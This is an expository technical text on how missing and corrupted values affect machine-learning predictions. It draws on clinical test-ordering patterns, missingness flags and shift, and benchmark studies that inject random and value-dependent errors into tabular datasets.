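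In one experiment, the models received only the patient's age, sex and race, and whether the record contained a given test. Whether the test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients without the test were more likely to survive for 211 of these tests and less likely for the other 22. The 22 include cholesterol tests and the prostate-specific antigen test, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

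The white blood cell count is a typical case. Of the 227,505 patients who had the test, 92.9% survived, compared with 96.1% of patients who did not have it, a figure calculated from the study's totals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high for patients who had the test.

Another experiment included only patients who had a test, and compared how survival varied with the test's result and with its timing. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low count (93.0%) or high count (91.4%) at 4 pm, because doctors rarely test people in the middle of the night unless they seem ill. The interval since the previous count mattered even more. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count taken within a day of the previous one, but 97.4% for those with a low count and 95.3% for those with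 a high count taken at least a year after the previous one.

For 210 of the tests, the models could also use the interval between two consecutive orders. In 174 of these, adding the timing or the result predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of those 174 tests (68%). The best model used both for 127 tests, timing alone for 21 and the result alone for 26. These counts cover when doctors ordered a test, not whether they ordered it, because a patient who was never tested has no result to compare.

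Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple. Each model covered one type of test and pooled inpatients with outpatients. A test at 4 am mostly indicates that the patient is already an inpatient, and controlling for clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival. A model with more information about each patient would gain less from the time of the test than these figures suggest.

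Sick patients have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using anaesthetists' standard scale of physical health. Patients in class 4 had five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. A researcher who keeps only patients with complete records therefore gets an unusually sick sample.

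A French dataset shows a blank that signals danger. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, analysed 678 adults whom a Bordeaux trauma centre admitted after high-speed accidents, 147 of them with severe injuries. One input was hypoxaemia, meaning that the patient needed extra oxygen to keep the oximeter reading above 96%. Their counts give these risks:

| Record of hypoxaemia | Patients | Share with severe injuries |
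|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 18.0% |
| No | 507 | 17.8% |
| Blank | 121 | 39.7% |

The recorded value alone gives almost no information about the injuries, while a blank is associated with more than double the risk. The paper gives the example of staff who skip the oximeter for patients who look well, which would make a blank reassuring. The opposite was true in Bordeaux, so an analyst should learn what a blank means from the data instead of assuming it.

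### The best predictor given the gaps

Let Y be the outcome, X_obs the values on record and M the pattern of gaps. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

E[Y | X_obs, M]

This is the average outcome among patients with the same recorded values and the same blanks. For a yes/no outcome, it is a probability. The most direct way to estimate it is to fit a separate model for each pattern of blanks. Two inputs that can be blank produce four patterns, but 20 produce over a million, so most patterns in a large record have too few patients to fit a model.

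Catoire and colleagues contrast this target with P(Y | X_obs), which ignores the pattern of missing values. Suppose a model predicts brain injury from whether the patient takes blood thinners. An unconscious patient can't answer the question, so a missing answer raises the probability of brain injury and any answer lowers it. Only a prediction that accounts for the pattern uses this evidence.

An analyst can estimate E[Y | X_obs, M] even when the gaps are MNAR. The training data contain patients with each common pattern of gaps, along with their recorded values and outcomes, and the calculation doesn't require the missing values. Estimating P(Y | X_obs), which ignores the pattern, is harder because it requires an assumption about the gaps, such as MAR. For example, to find the risk of everyone on blood thinners, the analyst would need the outcomes of patients who take them but whose answer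 is blank, and the data don't identify those patients.

The usual statistical ranking of methods is therefore reversed for prediction. Dropping incomplete rows can bias estimates for the population, but a model fitted to complete rows can still correctly predict the outcomes of future patients with complete rows, whatever caused the gaps. This holds if the model is flexible enough and doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. Catoire and colleagues simulated five mechanisms with up to 70% of one input missing. Methods that used the pattern of missing values came close to the lowest possible error under all five. Multiple imputation without the pattern did so only where the gaps carried no extra information about the outcome.

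### Lactate in an emergency department

In an invented example, an emergency department predicts which patients will deteriorate. It records every patient's age, and doctors order a lactate test for the patients who worry them. Results are 1, 2 or 4, and high lactate is a warning sign. Both age groups have the same number of patients in each column.

| | Lactate 1 | Lactate 2 | Lactate 4 | Not ordered |
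|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in each age group | 50 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Risk under 65 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Risk at 65 and over | 20% | 30% | 50% | 4% |

The median recorded lactate is 2. A flexible model, which can learn a separate risk for each combination of inputs, gives these predictions for patients under 65:

| Method | Lactate 1 | Lactate 2 | Lactate 4 | Not ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
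| Drop incomplete rows, then enter 2 for new patients without a test | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Median imputation | 10% | 6.5% | 40% | 6.5% |
| Median imputation plus a flag | 10% | 20% | 40% | 2% |

Dropping rows gives the right risks for tested patients but a risk ten times too high for untested ones. Median imputation mixes 100 tested patients, of whom 20 deteriorate, with 300 untested patients, of whom 6 do. The resulting risk, 26 in 400, is wrong for both groups and makes a lactate of 2 look safer than a lactate of 1. Adding a missingness flag, a column that contains 1 for imputed values and 0 for real ones, lets the model separate the two groups and makes every prediction correct.

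Even perfect imputation would do worse than the flag. Suppose all 600 untested patients had a lactate of 1 and an imputation method filled in every value correctly. Without a flag, the model would combine 50 tested patients under 65 with 300 untested ones and give them all a risk of 3.1%, when the correct figures are 10% for the tested patients and 2% for the untested ones. The doctor's worry provides information that the lactate value doesn't, and imputing the missing values erases the only record of that worry.

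To estimate its patients' average lactate, the hospital would need to fill in the missing values correctly, at least on average. The true average here is 1.5, but the recorded values average 2.25 and median imputation gives 2.1. The model with the flag doesn't help estimate the average, even though it predicts perfectly, because prediction requires only the outcomes of people with similar records.

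The model must also be able to use the flag. Being 65 or over adds ten points of risk among tested patients but only two among the untested. In a linear model, the flag shifts the predicted risk of both age groups by the same amount, so the model can't reproduce this difference unless the analyst adds an interaction term, which lets the effect of age depend on the flag.

Catoire and colleagues suspect that this problem affected their Bordeaux results. They compared methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Separate models for each pattern scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with flags 0.299. Predicting 21.7% for everybody would have scored 0.170, slightly worse than the separate models but better than the other two methods. A missing interaction can hardly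 explain a score so much worse than a constant forecast's, so this comparison is weak evidence about flags. The raw difference in risk between blank and recorded hypoxaemia is more convincing.

### When a crude fill is enough

Under certain conditions, an analyst can do without careful imputation. As Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) recount in *Imputation for prediction*, Josse and colleagues proved in 2019 that filling every gap with the column's mean can lead to the best possible predictions. Le Morvan and colleagues extended this in 2021 to every missingness mechanism and almost every deterministic rule for filling gaps. The results require a universally consistent learner, which approaches the best possible prediction as the data grow, whatever the true relationship.

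The theorems rely on the fill value identifying patients who were not tested. If lactate is continuous, almost no tested patient has a value exactly equal to the mean, so a flexible model can learn a separate risk for patients whose missing values were filled with the mean. Median imputation failed in the emergency department because 200 tested patients had a lactate of 2, the same as the fill value. Entering −1 instead would have worked without a flag. A flag is safer in practice because laboratories round their results, so tested patients can share the fill value.

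A value that stands in for a missing test result works only if it means the same thing in training and in use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios, with 100,000 patients to develop a model and another 100,000 to check it. When the finished model was used with mean imputation, developing it with any other method produced miscalibrated risks, even with multiple imputation, which medical researchers often prefer. They therefore recommend deciding, before training a model, how to handle missing values at the bedside.

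Accurate imputation does matter for linear models, because they can't respond to one particular value differently from the values around it. If the outcome is a linear function of the complete inputs, the best prediction applies that function to the best possible imputation. The theorems also assume unlimited data, which hospitals don't have.

### Small returns from better imputation

Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured how much accurate imputation matters in practice. They took 19 tables with numeric inputs and outcomes, deleted 20% or 50% of the input values completely at random, and filled the gaps in four ways: the column mean, a linear method that predicts each column from the others, missForest, and a fast formula based on the correlations between columns. They chose random gaps because they are the most favorable case for imputation.

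The researchers then trained three kinds of model on the filled tables, with and without flags: a plain neural network; SAINT, a more elaborate neural network for tables; and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each table and model, they fitted a line showing how much the R-squared of the predictions rises as the R-squared of the imputed values rises.

The slope, or the gain in prediction per unit of imputation R-squared, rarely exceeded 0.1. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, it averaged about 0.025 or less. With half the values missing, the best and worst imputation methods differed by an average of 0.3 in R-squared, which would improve XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075. On a table about bicycle hire, the plain network had a slope of 0.23 without flags for missing values and −0.01 with them. The combination of missForest,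 XGBoost and flags did well on average but beat all the others on only four of the 19 tables.

Better imputation improved predictions more reliably when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that were linear in the inputs. This fits the theory, and it means studies on artificial linear data can overstate how reliably careful imputation helps with real outcomes.

Flags improved predictions even though the gaps were random and carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that flags help because an imputed number needs different treatment from a measured one. Suppose patients deteriorate whenever their lactate exceeds 2. A measured value of 2.1 makes deterioration certain, but if 2.1 is a guess for a value that could lie anywhere between 1 and 3.2, the risk is only 55%. With a flag, the model can treat the two cases differently. The benefit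 disappeared when the researchers shuffled each row's flags, which preserved the number of gaps but not their location.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux repeated the experiment with values missing not at random (MNAR), making higher values more likely to be missing. Better imputation helped even less. For XGBoost and SAINT without flags marking the missing values, it slightly reduced accuracy on average, probably because a realistic guess, unlike the mean, is not recognisable as a filled-in value. Naturally missing values in health data seem to behave similarly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux summarise a 2022 benchmark on large health databases by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, in which no method was significantly better than filling in the mean and adding a flag.

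### When ordering habits change

All these results assume that gaps arise in the same way during training and use. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, define a missingness shift as a change in the gaps alone. The joint distribution of the true inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), stays the same, but the mechanism differs:

P_training(M | X, Y) ≠ P_use(M | X, Y)

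The odds rule from the song ratings shows how a blank changes a prediction. Among patients with the same recorded values, a blank multiplies the odds of an outcome by how often blanks occur with the outcome divided by how often they occur without it. In Bordeaux, the odds of severe injury were 147/531 = 0.28, and hypoxaemia was left blank 32.7/13.7 = 2.4 times as often for severely injured patients as for the others. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.66, or a probability of 39.7%, as in the earlier table. If new equipment made blanks equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the risk after a blank would be 21.7%, but a model trained on the old records would still predict 39.7%.

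Suppose the emergency department starts measuring everyone's lactate on arrival. The 600 patients whose result used to be blank now have a recorded 1. The model with the flag learned to assign a risk of 10% or 20%, depending on age, to a recorded 1, because only patients who worried a doctor had a result. It now predicts that 200 of the 1,000 patients will deteriorate, although only 128 will. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, measured against the actual risk of patients with the same record.

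| Method | Doctors choose whom to test | Everyone has the test |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete rows, enter 2 for gaps | 17.3 | 9.1 |
| Median imputation | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Median imputation plus a flag | 0 | 9.1 |
| Perfect imputation without a flag | 3.7 | 0 |

The model with the flag is perfect before the change and badly wrong after it. A model trained only on complete rows, without the flag, is just as wrong after the change, so leaving out the flags gives no protection by itself. Both models learned the risk of patients whom a doctor had chosen to test. Only perfect imputation is safe here, and no real method could have achieved it, because nothing in the recorded values indicated that the untested patients all had a lactate of 1.

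*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) describes the same danger for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A model that treats missing troponin tests as random would probably predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that runs the test more regularly.

A cut in testing is more dangerous, because the model then underestimates risk. If a shortage makes the emergency department skip half the lactate tests at random, the untested patients under 65 will include 100 who would previously have been tested. The risk among all untested patients under 65 then rises from 2% to 7.1%, but the model still predicts 2%.

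Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor stays the same however much the rates of gaps change, provided that the data include flags and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on columns without gaps. Under these conditions, the ratio in the odds rule is 1 both before and after the change. A blank becomes unreliable after a change of policy because of the same dependence that makes it useful for prediction.

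Even random gaps cause trouble when records don't mark which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues used a healthcare provider's records, which listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3% according to public health data. The other vaccinated patients had presumably had their injections elsewhere, and the records didn't distinguish them from unvaccinated people. If the true share was 80%, two thirds of the patients without a recorded vaccination were in fact vaccinated. Adding a question to the intake form could quickly bring that fraction close to zero without any change in the patients' health.

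The damage in such cases has no upper limit. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one input raises the outcome directly but also lowers a second input that raises the outcome, so the two effects cancel. Let X₂ = −3X₁ + noise and Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. If the hospital stops recording X₁ and stores zeros instead, the old model's prediction is just X₂. Its mean squared error is 10, against 2 for always guessing the average, and larger coefficients can make the gap arbitrarily large. When values turn into zeros at random, independently of everything else, one can correct a linear model by comparing how often each column is nonzero in the old and new data, without any outcomes from the new setting.

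### Evidence from real records

Few studies have measured how much missingness shift harms actual clinical models. Catoire and colleagues named it as a risk but did not test it. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, knew of no earlier work on how such shifts affect models that use the timing of observations.

The researchers used a natural experiment in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Staff order tests differently at weekends, so the researchers trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. The models used 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict death after that period. The researchers' own network, DeepJoint, also learns to predict which tests will come next and when. It was more robust to the change than models that did not account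 for the ordering process.

This contradicts the common precaution of discarding test-ordering patterns so that a model will work elsewhere. The lactate example suggests why this precaution can fail, since the recorded values still come only from patients whom doctors chose to test. Still, weekdays and weekends in the same database differ only mildly compared with the change to a new testing policy or a hospital in another country.

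In contrast, Tohyama (2026), cited in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), associated features of the observation process with a larger shift between databases. The study evaluated models that predict death from sepsis on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD. Both findings may be right, because a larger shift in the inputs does not necessarily make predictions worse.

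Refitting the imputation to new data is only a partial remedy. In one simulation by Tsvetanova and colleagues, whether a value was missing depended only on a fully recorded input during development, but later also on the missing value itself and the outcome. Refitting reduced the bias in the model's measured performance but did not remove it. Agniel and colleagues recommend that any model using test-ordering patterns be updated as practice changes.

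A model can also cause the shift. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, a study of bloodstream infections from catheters, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) warn that clinicians may adapt their decisions to a model once it is in use. Suppose a risk score treats an unordered lactate test as reassuring, and doctors begin to skip the test for patients with low scores. Some patients they would once have tested then have no lactate result, which lowers their scores further.

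## Random and value-dependent errors compared on 50 tabular datasets

Hospital records contain real gaps, but they can't show how the same model would have performed with random ones. That comparison requires clean tables that an experimenter can corrupt with both random and value-dependent errors. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, February 2026) did this with 50 tables from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare methods. The label is a category in 35 of the tables and a number in the other 15. The smallest table has 145 rows and the largest 48,842.

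The researchers corrupted about 10% of the input cells in the training data. They left the labels correct and the test data clean.

### The two recipes

Both modes corrupt some columns more than others. One column in 16 has errors in 40% of its cells, one in eight has errors in 20%, one in four has errors in 10%, and the rest have errors in 5%. In the table, p is the column's corruption rate and "spread" is the column's standard deviation.

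| | Random mode | Value-dependent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Add normally distributed noise, one tenth as large as the column's spread | Rescale the column to run from 0 to 1, then add noise 18% as large as its spread, multiplied by 1 + 3x, where x is the true value |
| Categories | Replace with any other category, all equally likely | Replace with one fixed alternative 70% of the time, otherwise with a random one |
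| Missing numbers | Delete 30% of the corrupted cells | Delete with probability p × (distance from the median) / (2 × interquartile range), up to 50% |
| Missing categories | Delete 30% of the corrupted cells | Delete with probability p × (1 − the category's share of the column) |
| Spreading | None | Make a third of the numeric columns "anchors"; where an anchor is corrupted, each other number in the row has a 60% chance of getting noise too |

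The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. In a column with p = 20%, a number two interquartile ranges from the median has a 20% chance of being deleted, while a number at the median is never deleted. An entry has a 19% chance of being deleted if its category makes up 5% of the column, and a 4% chance if its category makes up 80%. The fixed alternative to a category is the next one on a list, and the first category follows the last.

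Sabella and colleagues then filled each missing numeric value with its column's median and every other missing value with its column's most common category. They trained each model on five different splits of the data and averaged the test scores.

### How much of the loss random errors cause

The averages below are multiplied by 100. The neural network is a plain one, with no protection against errors.

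| | Clean | Random | Value-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, neural network | 78.76 | 75.96 | 74.93 |
| F1, linear model | 73.60 | 71.44 | 70.66 |
| R-squared, neural network | 68.52 | 59.66 | 56.63 |
| R-squared, linear model | 53.57 | 44.81 | 42.69 |

For the neural network, random errors lowered F1 by 2.8 points and value-dependent errors lowered it by 3.8. R-squared fell by 8.9 points with random errors and 11.9 with value-dependent errors. Testing only random errors would have revealed about three quarters of the loss on each measure.

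The R-squared figures depend heavily on one table, though. On Bike Sharing, the network fell from 92.79 to 27.35 under random errors and to 25.24 under value-dependent ones. The drop under random errors is more than half of the network's total loss from such errors across the 15 tables. The linear model fell from 68.18 to −32.45, far worse than always guessing the average. Modest errors in a tenth of the cells should not hurt a linear model that much, so the cause is probably in how the table was processed. In a simple average of the other 14 tables, the network loses 3.5 points to random errors and 6.9 to value-dependent ones, so random errors account for only half of the damage.

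The network scored lower with value-dependent errors than with random errors on 36 datasets, higher on 13, and the same on one. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest differences were on Parkinson, where R-squared fell from 80.34 on clean data to 64.86 with random errors and 49.29 with value-dependent errors, and on Iranian Churn, where F1 fell from 88.44 to 80.42 and 71.86 under the same conditions.

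Differences on a single small dataset mean much less. On Heart Failure, which has 299 patients, the network scored 62.85 with clean data and 69.45 with random errors. With only about 60 test patients per split, luck is a simpler explanation for the increase than a real benefit from corruption, which can occasionally help by acting as a penalty on large weights.

### Why Car Evaluation collapsed and Mushroom did not

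The biggest loss in F1 was on Car Evaluation, where the network scored 98.23 with clean data, 66.27 with random errors and 67.40 with value-dependent ones. Random errors lowered the score by almost a third, slightly more than value-dependent errors did.

The table rates cars from six categorical inputs, such as price and safety. If each cell has a 10% chance of an error, independently of the others, the share of rows with at least one error is

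1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

So nearly half of the training rows describe the wrong car. The table lists each of the 1,728 possible combinations exactly once, so a wrong entry turns one car into another while keeping the original car's rating, and there are no duplicate rows to offset the mistake.

However, a model can still perform well when most of its training rows contain errors. Mushroom has 22 categorical inputs, so by the same calculation 90% of its rows would contain an error. The network still scored 99.94 with random errors and 99.82 with value-dependent ones, against 99.96 with clean data. Many of a mushroom's features indicate whether it is poisonous, so a wrong entry in one column does little harm when the others are right. In Car Evaluation, each input supplies information that the others don't.

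The fixed swaps made little difference on Car Evaluation, probably because they were too rare. In a column with four equally common categories and 10% of cells swapped, 90% of the cells marked "high" are truly "high" in either mode. Under fixed swaps, eight in ten of the remaining cells come from a single category, while under random swaps they come equally from the other three categories. As with wrong labels, concentrated errors change the best guess only when they become about as common as correct entries, and even the worst columns stay below that point.

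Which type of error does more harm on this table also depends on the model. The linear model did worse with value-dependent errors (60.40) than with random ones (65.50), so the network's one-point difference is weak evidence that random swaps are more harmful.

### A difference in dose

The two modes differ in the size of the errors as well as in how the errors depend on the data. In the random mode, the noise variance is 1% of the column's variance everywhere. In the value-dependent mode, it is 3.16% of the column's variance multiplied by (1 + 3x)².

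| Position in the column's range | Random noise, share of column variance | Value-dependent noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (x = 0) | 1% | 3.2% | 3 |
| Middle (x = 0.5) | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Top (x = 1) | 1% | 51% | 51 |

Even the weakest value-dependent noise is three times as strong as the random noise. Noise that strong would probably have done more harm than the random mode even if the experimenters had added it equally to every value, regardless of x.

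The random noise is too weak to be much of a test. Noise of this size in 7% of a column's cells flattens a straight line's slope by less than 0.1%, according to the slope formula from the oximeter section. Most of the damage from the random mode must therefore come from missing values and swapped categories.

The number of deleted values is better matched, at least for numeric columns. If a column follows a bell curve, the average distance from the median is 0.80 standard deviations and the interquartile range is 1.35, so the average chance of deletion is

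p × 0.80 / (2 × 1.35) = 0.30 × p

This is the same 30% of the corruption rate as in the random mode. When a random gap is filled with the median, the average squared error equals the column's variance. The error is twice as large when extreme values are more likely to disappear, because the missing values then lie further from the median.

It is possible to add these pieces up for a numeric column with a corruption rate of 10%. The random mode adds a mean squared error of about 3% of the column's variance, nearly all of it from gaps. The value-dependent mode adds about 6% from gaps and up to 2% from noise, or 8% in total. Roughly three fifths of the increase comes from which values are deleted, which is a true effect of structure. The rest comes mostly from stronger noise. (Squared error in the inputs is only a rough guide to the harm done to a model.)

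In categorical columns, the two modes delete cells at different rates. The value-dependent mode deletes 0.5 × p of the cells in a column with two equally common categories and 0.75 × p in a column with four, compared with 0.3 × p in the random mode. This makes the Car Evaluation result more surprising, because the value-dependent mode deleted more cells but did slightly less harm to the network.

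The spreading rule, as the paper describes it, adds more errors. Suppose a table has six numeric columns, two of them anchors, and every column starts with errors in 10% of its cells. At least one anchor is corrupted in 19% of rows, so the rule corrupts each of the other columns in about 11% of rows, and their error rate rises to about 20%. With 30 numeric columns and ten anchors, it would rise to about 45%. These extra errors are fairly small, and they do not necessarily hurt a model whose columns carry overlapping information. On one breast cancer table with 30 numeric inputs, the network scored 96.12 with clean data and 96.49 in the value-dependent mode.

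### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of structure, random and value-dependent errors should match in the number of wrong cells per column, the number of missing values and the size of the errors. They should also match in the number of damaged rows, unless the experiment is about errors that occur together.

Shuffling the errors would achieve most of this. An experimenter could create value-dependent errors, record how much each number changed, and then apply the same changes to randomly chosen rows of the column. They could shuffle the positions of the gaps in the same way. This would remove the link to the true values while keeping the total amount of corruption the same. Shuffling all columns together would keep errors from the same row together, while shuffling each column separately would spread them across rows. Comparing the two would show how much that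 spreading matters. Wei and colleagues used similar logic when they matched artificial label errors on their photographs to the human transition matrix.

The error generator used by Chandler and colleagues has separate settings for error type, mechanism and rate, so a user can change the mechanism alone. *MIRRAMS* (2025), a study of models for tables with missing values, compares values missing completely at random (MCAR) with values missing not at random (MNAR) at the same two rates, 15% and 30%.

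The results of Chandler and colleagues hint that the structure of errors matters even when the amount of error is the same. They ran an automatic cleaning method on tables with errors from each mechanism. It found about 65% of the errors in each case, but the benefit to a model's predictions varied. The median improvement was 0.7% for errors completely at random, 2.8% for errors that depended on the same column and 3.5% for errors that depended on another column. Since finding a similar share of the errors helped more when they were structured, the structured errors had probably done more damage. This evidence is indirect because the improvement also depends on how good the replacement values are, and because their tool has errors in the held-out data, not the training data.

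### Holding back unreliable columns

QuAIL, the remedy that Sabella and colleagues were testing, uses the fact that organisations often know which columns are unreliable without knowing which cells are wrong. A hospital may know that one device is old, for example. Each column j gets a quality score q between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the column by a learned weight g, called a gate, before using it. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

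penalty = λ × average over columns of φ(1 − q_j) × (g_j − anchor_j)²

The anchor here is a reference value for the gate, unrelated to the anchor columns in the corruption recipe. The function φ increases with 1 − q, so the penalty for moving a gate away from its anchor is larger for an unreliable column. In the simplest version, φ(1 − q) = 1 − q, so a column with a quality of 0.95 has a penalty weight of 0.05, and one with a quality of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4, eight times as much. Every few passes through the data, the method resets each anchor to its gate's current value, so an unreliable column can still gain influence, but only slowly.

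A network can make up for a gate of 0.5 by doubling the weights that follow it, so the gates do not strictly limit a column's influence. The penalty mainly slows the network's adjustment to unreliable columns. Since training stops when validation scores no longer improve, the network may have less time to fit the errors in those columns.

The researchers also tested curriculum learning, which starts with mostly clean rows and gradually adds more corrupted ones.

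| | Plain network | Curriculum | QuAIL | QuAIL's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, random | 75.96 | 74.95 | 76.68 | 0.99% |
| F1, value-dependent | 74.93 | 74.32 | 76.51 | 1.90% |
| R-squared, random | 59.66 | 55.49 | 61.24 | 2.99% |
| R-squared, value-dependent | 56.63 | 55.56 | 57.55 | 1.30% |

QuAIL recovered about 40% of the F1 lost to value-dependent errors, but only 8% of the lost R-squared. Curriculum learning did worse than the plain network on average, even though it received the exact share of wrong cells in every row, which no real user would know. Sabella and colleagues conclude that choosing among rows may not be enough when errors are specific to certain columns. There may also be too few clean rows. In a table with 16 inputs and independent errors in 10% of cells, only 19% of rows have no errors.

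Part of QuAIL's gain may come from extra tuning. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for the plain network, then searched for good QuAIL settings using the eight best network designs. A plain network given the same number of additional attempts might also have improved by about one percent. The gains were largest on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows (2.95%, against 0.72% above 10,000 rows). Sabella and colleagues suggest that errors do more harm when data are scarce. This is plausible, but lucky settings also affect results most on small tables.

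### Random errors in much larger doses

An earlier study of tables shows how much results depend on the size of the errors. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, tested 15 algorithms on nine datasets and raised the level of corruption in steps of 10% up to 100%. All of the errors were random. (Mohammed and colleagues published the journal version in 2025, and the QuAIL paper cites it as evidence that damage is not proportional to the amount of corruption.)

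The other study scaled its noise to each column's average, while QuAIL scaled its random noise to the column's spread, so noise levels that both would describe as around 10% can differ greatly in size. For example, one table of used Volkswagens includes the year of each car as an input. At the other study's lowest level, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 32% of the average, which is about 640 years for cars from around 2017. If the cars' years had a spread of two years, QuAIL's random noise would be about ten weeks.

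Noise in the inputs had its strongest effect on this table. Budach and colleagues note that the table has the fewest columns of the three they used for predicting numbers. The year column may be a better explanation, since even the lowest level of noise erases the information in it.

Their results for gaps were milder. When they deleted values from the training data only, most classifiers' performance fell little until about 40% of the values were missing. They filled each gap with an impossible value, such as −1 for an age. As with the hospital tests, a flexible model can learn to treat such a value separately. The value never appears in clean test data, so what the model learned from the gaps does no harm. QuAIL's experiments may have made gaps more damaging by filling them with the median, which mixes them with real values.

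Classifiers did worse in the opposite situation. When trained on complete data and tested on data with many gaps, they scored below a rule that always picks the most common class. Models that predict numbers also did worst in this situation, and they improved when the training data had gaps too. Unlike the classifiers, they lost a lot of accuracy from gaps in the training data alone. Random forests were the most robust in most of these tests. QuAIL's comparison includes no tree-based models, so its averages are weak evidence about the methods that many analysts use for tables.

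Wrong labels, which QuAIL left out, did limited damage at lower error rates. With 20% of the training labels changed at random, most classifiers lost no more than 10% of their F1 score.

### Diminishing returns, and noise against gaps

Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, looked for a general formula linking the share of corrupted data to a model's score in two very different settings. In one, a classifier built on the language model BERT learned eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, using training text in which each word had a probability p of being masked. In the other, a network learned to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction where each vehicle had a probability p of going undetected. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Ma (2024), lists the scores.

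| Share missing | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language score (average above chance) | 0.467 | 0.459 | 0.391 | 0.165 |
| Traffic score (higher means shorter queues) | 410 | 403 | 376 | 232 |

In both tasks, losing the first tenth of the data costs less than 2% of the score, and most of the loss comes near the end. Liu and Ma fitted this curve:

S = a × (1 − e^(−λ(1 − p)))

Here S is the score, a sets its scale and λ sets how quickly it levels off as the data improve. The best-fitting λ is 3.5 for language, where the curve explains 99.5% of the variation in the scores, and 7.5 for traffic, where it explains 95.6%.

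Their explanation is that a model learns patterns, each of which appears λ times on average in the complete data. If a share p of the data is missing, λ(1 − p) copies of each pattern remain on average, and the chance that none remain is e^(−λ(1 − p)). With λ = 3.5, a model misses 3% of the patterns when the data are complete and 17% when half are missing.

Liu and Ma interpret the larger λ for traffic as a sign that the task is more sensitive to corruption. For gaps, the formula implies the opposite, because more copies of each pattern mean that more can be lost. Consistent with this, hiding half the vehicles lowered the traffic score by 8%, while masking half the words lowered the language score by 16%. Also, if missing copies were the only problem, twice as much data would make up for losing half of it, but in their experiments more data helped without fully restoring the score.

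The curve that Liu and Ma call universal doesn't fit Car Evaluation well. With λ = 3.5, corrupting 10% of the data should lower the score by about 1%, but it lowered the score on Car Evaluation by almost a third. Liu and Ma fitted the curve only to missing data, whereas most of the errors in Car Evaluation were wrong categories.

In the traffic task, wrong values did much more harm than missing ones. The trained controller did worse than lights on a fixed schedule once noise exceeded 10%, but undetected vehicles had this effect only at around 80%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of road cells and the second is a share of vehicles. The controller sees the road as about 960 cells, each marked as occupied or empty. If 60 are occupied, failing to detect 10% of vehicles hides six, while replacing 10% of the cells with random marks hides three vehicles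 and invents 45. The noise also affected the rewards the controller learned from.

Undetected vehicles are the value-dependent error here, as defined in the background section, because an occupied cell can be recorded as empty but never the reverse. This error is mild because it shrinks every queue by the same proportion on average, so the longest queue usually still looks longest. The random marks add nonexistent vehicles to empty and busy lanes alike, which hides the difference between them.

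The language task allows a fairer comparison of noise and gaps, because Liu and Ma filled masked words with a mixture of correct and random ones. The score was lower when all the replacements were random than when the words were left masked, so noise did more harm than gaps in the same places. With up to 40% of words masked, filling them in helped as long as no more than about 68% of the replacements were wrong. When 30% of the words were missing, guessing them with BERT raised the score by 0.046. Another real method, based on the similarity of word meanings, lowered it.

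This ranking does not hold for QuAIL's numeric columns. A random word is unrelated to the word it replaces, but QuAIL's random noise changes a number by only about a tenth of the column's spread. Filling a missing value with the median produces an average squared error 100 times as large as that noise does.

The effect of missing data also depends on which values are lost. In another version of the traffic experiment, the controller received no data from the part of each lane furthest from the junction. Its score dropped sharply only when more than 70% of each lane was hidden. With 70% of vehicles hidden at random, its score had already fallen by 15%, because some of the missing vehicles were in the queues at the lights.

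## A search for the most damaging pattern of missing values

In the 50-table comparison, the experimenters chose one value-dependent recipe in advance. Another recipe with the same number of errors might have done much more harm, but there are too many to try by hand. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search with a program called SAVAGE. The user supplies a table, a limit on the share of rows that may contain errors, and a pipeline, the sequence of cleaning, filling and training steps that turns a table into a model. SAVAGE looks for the error pattern that lowers the model's score the most.

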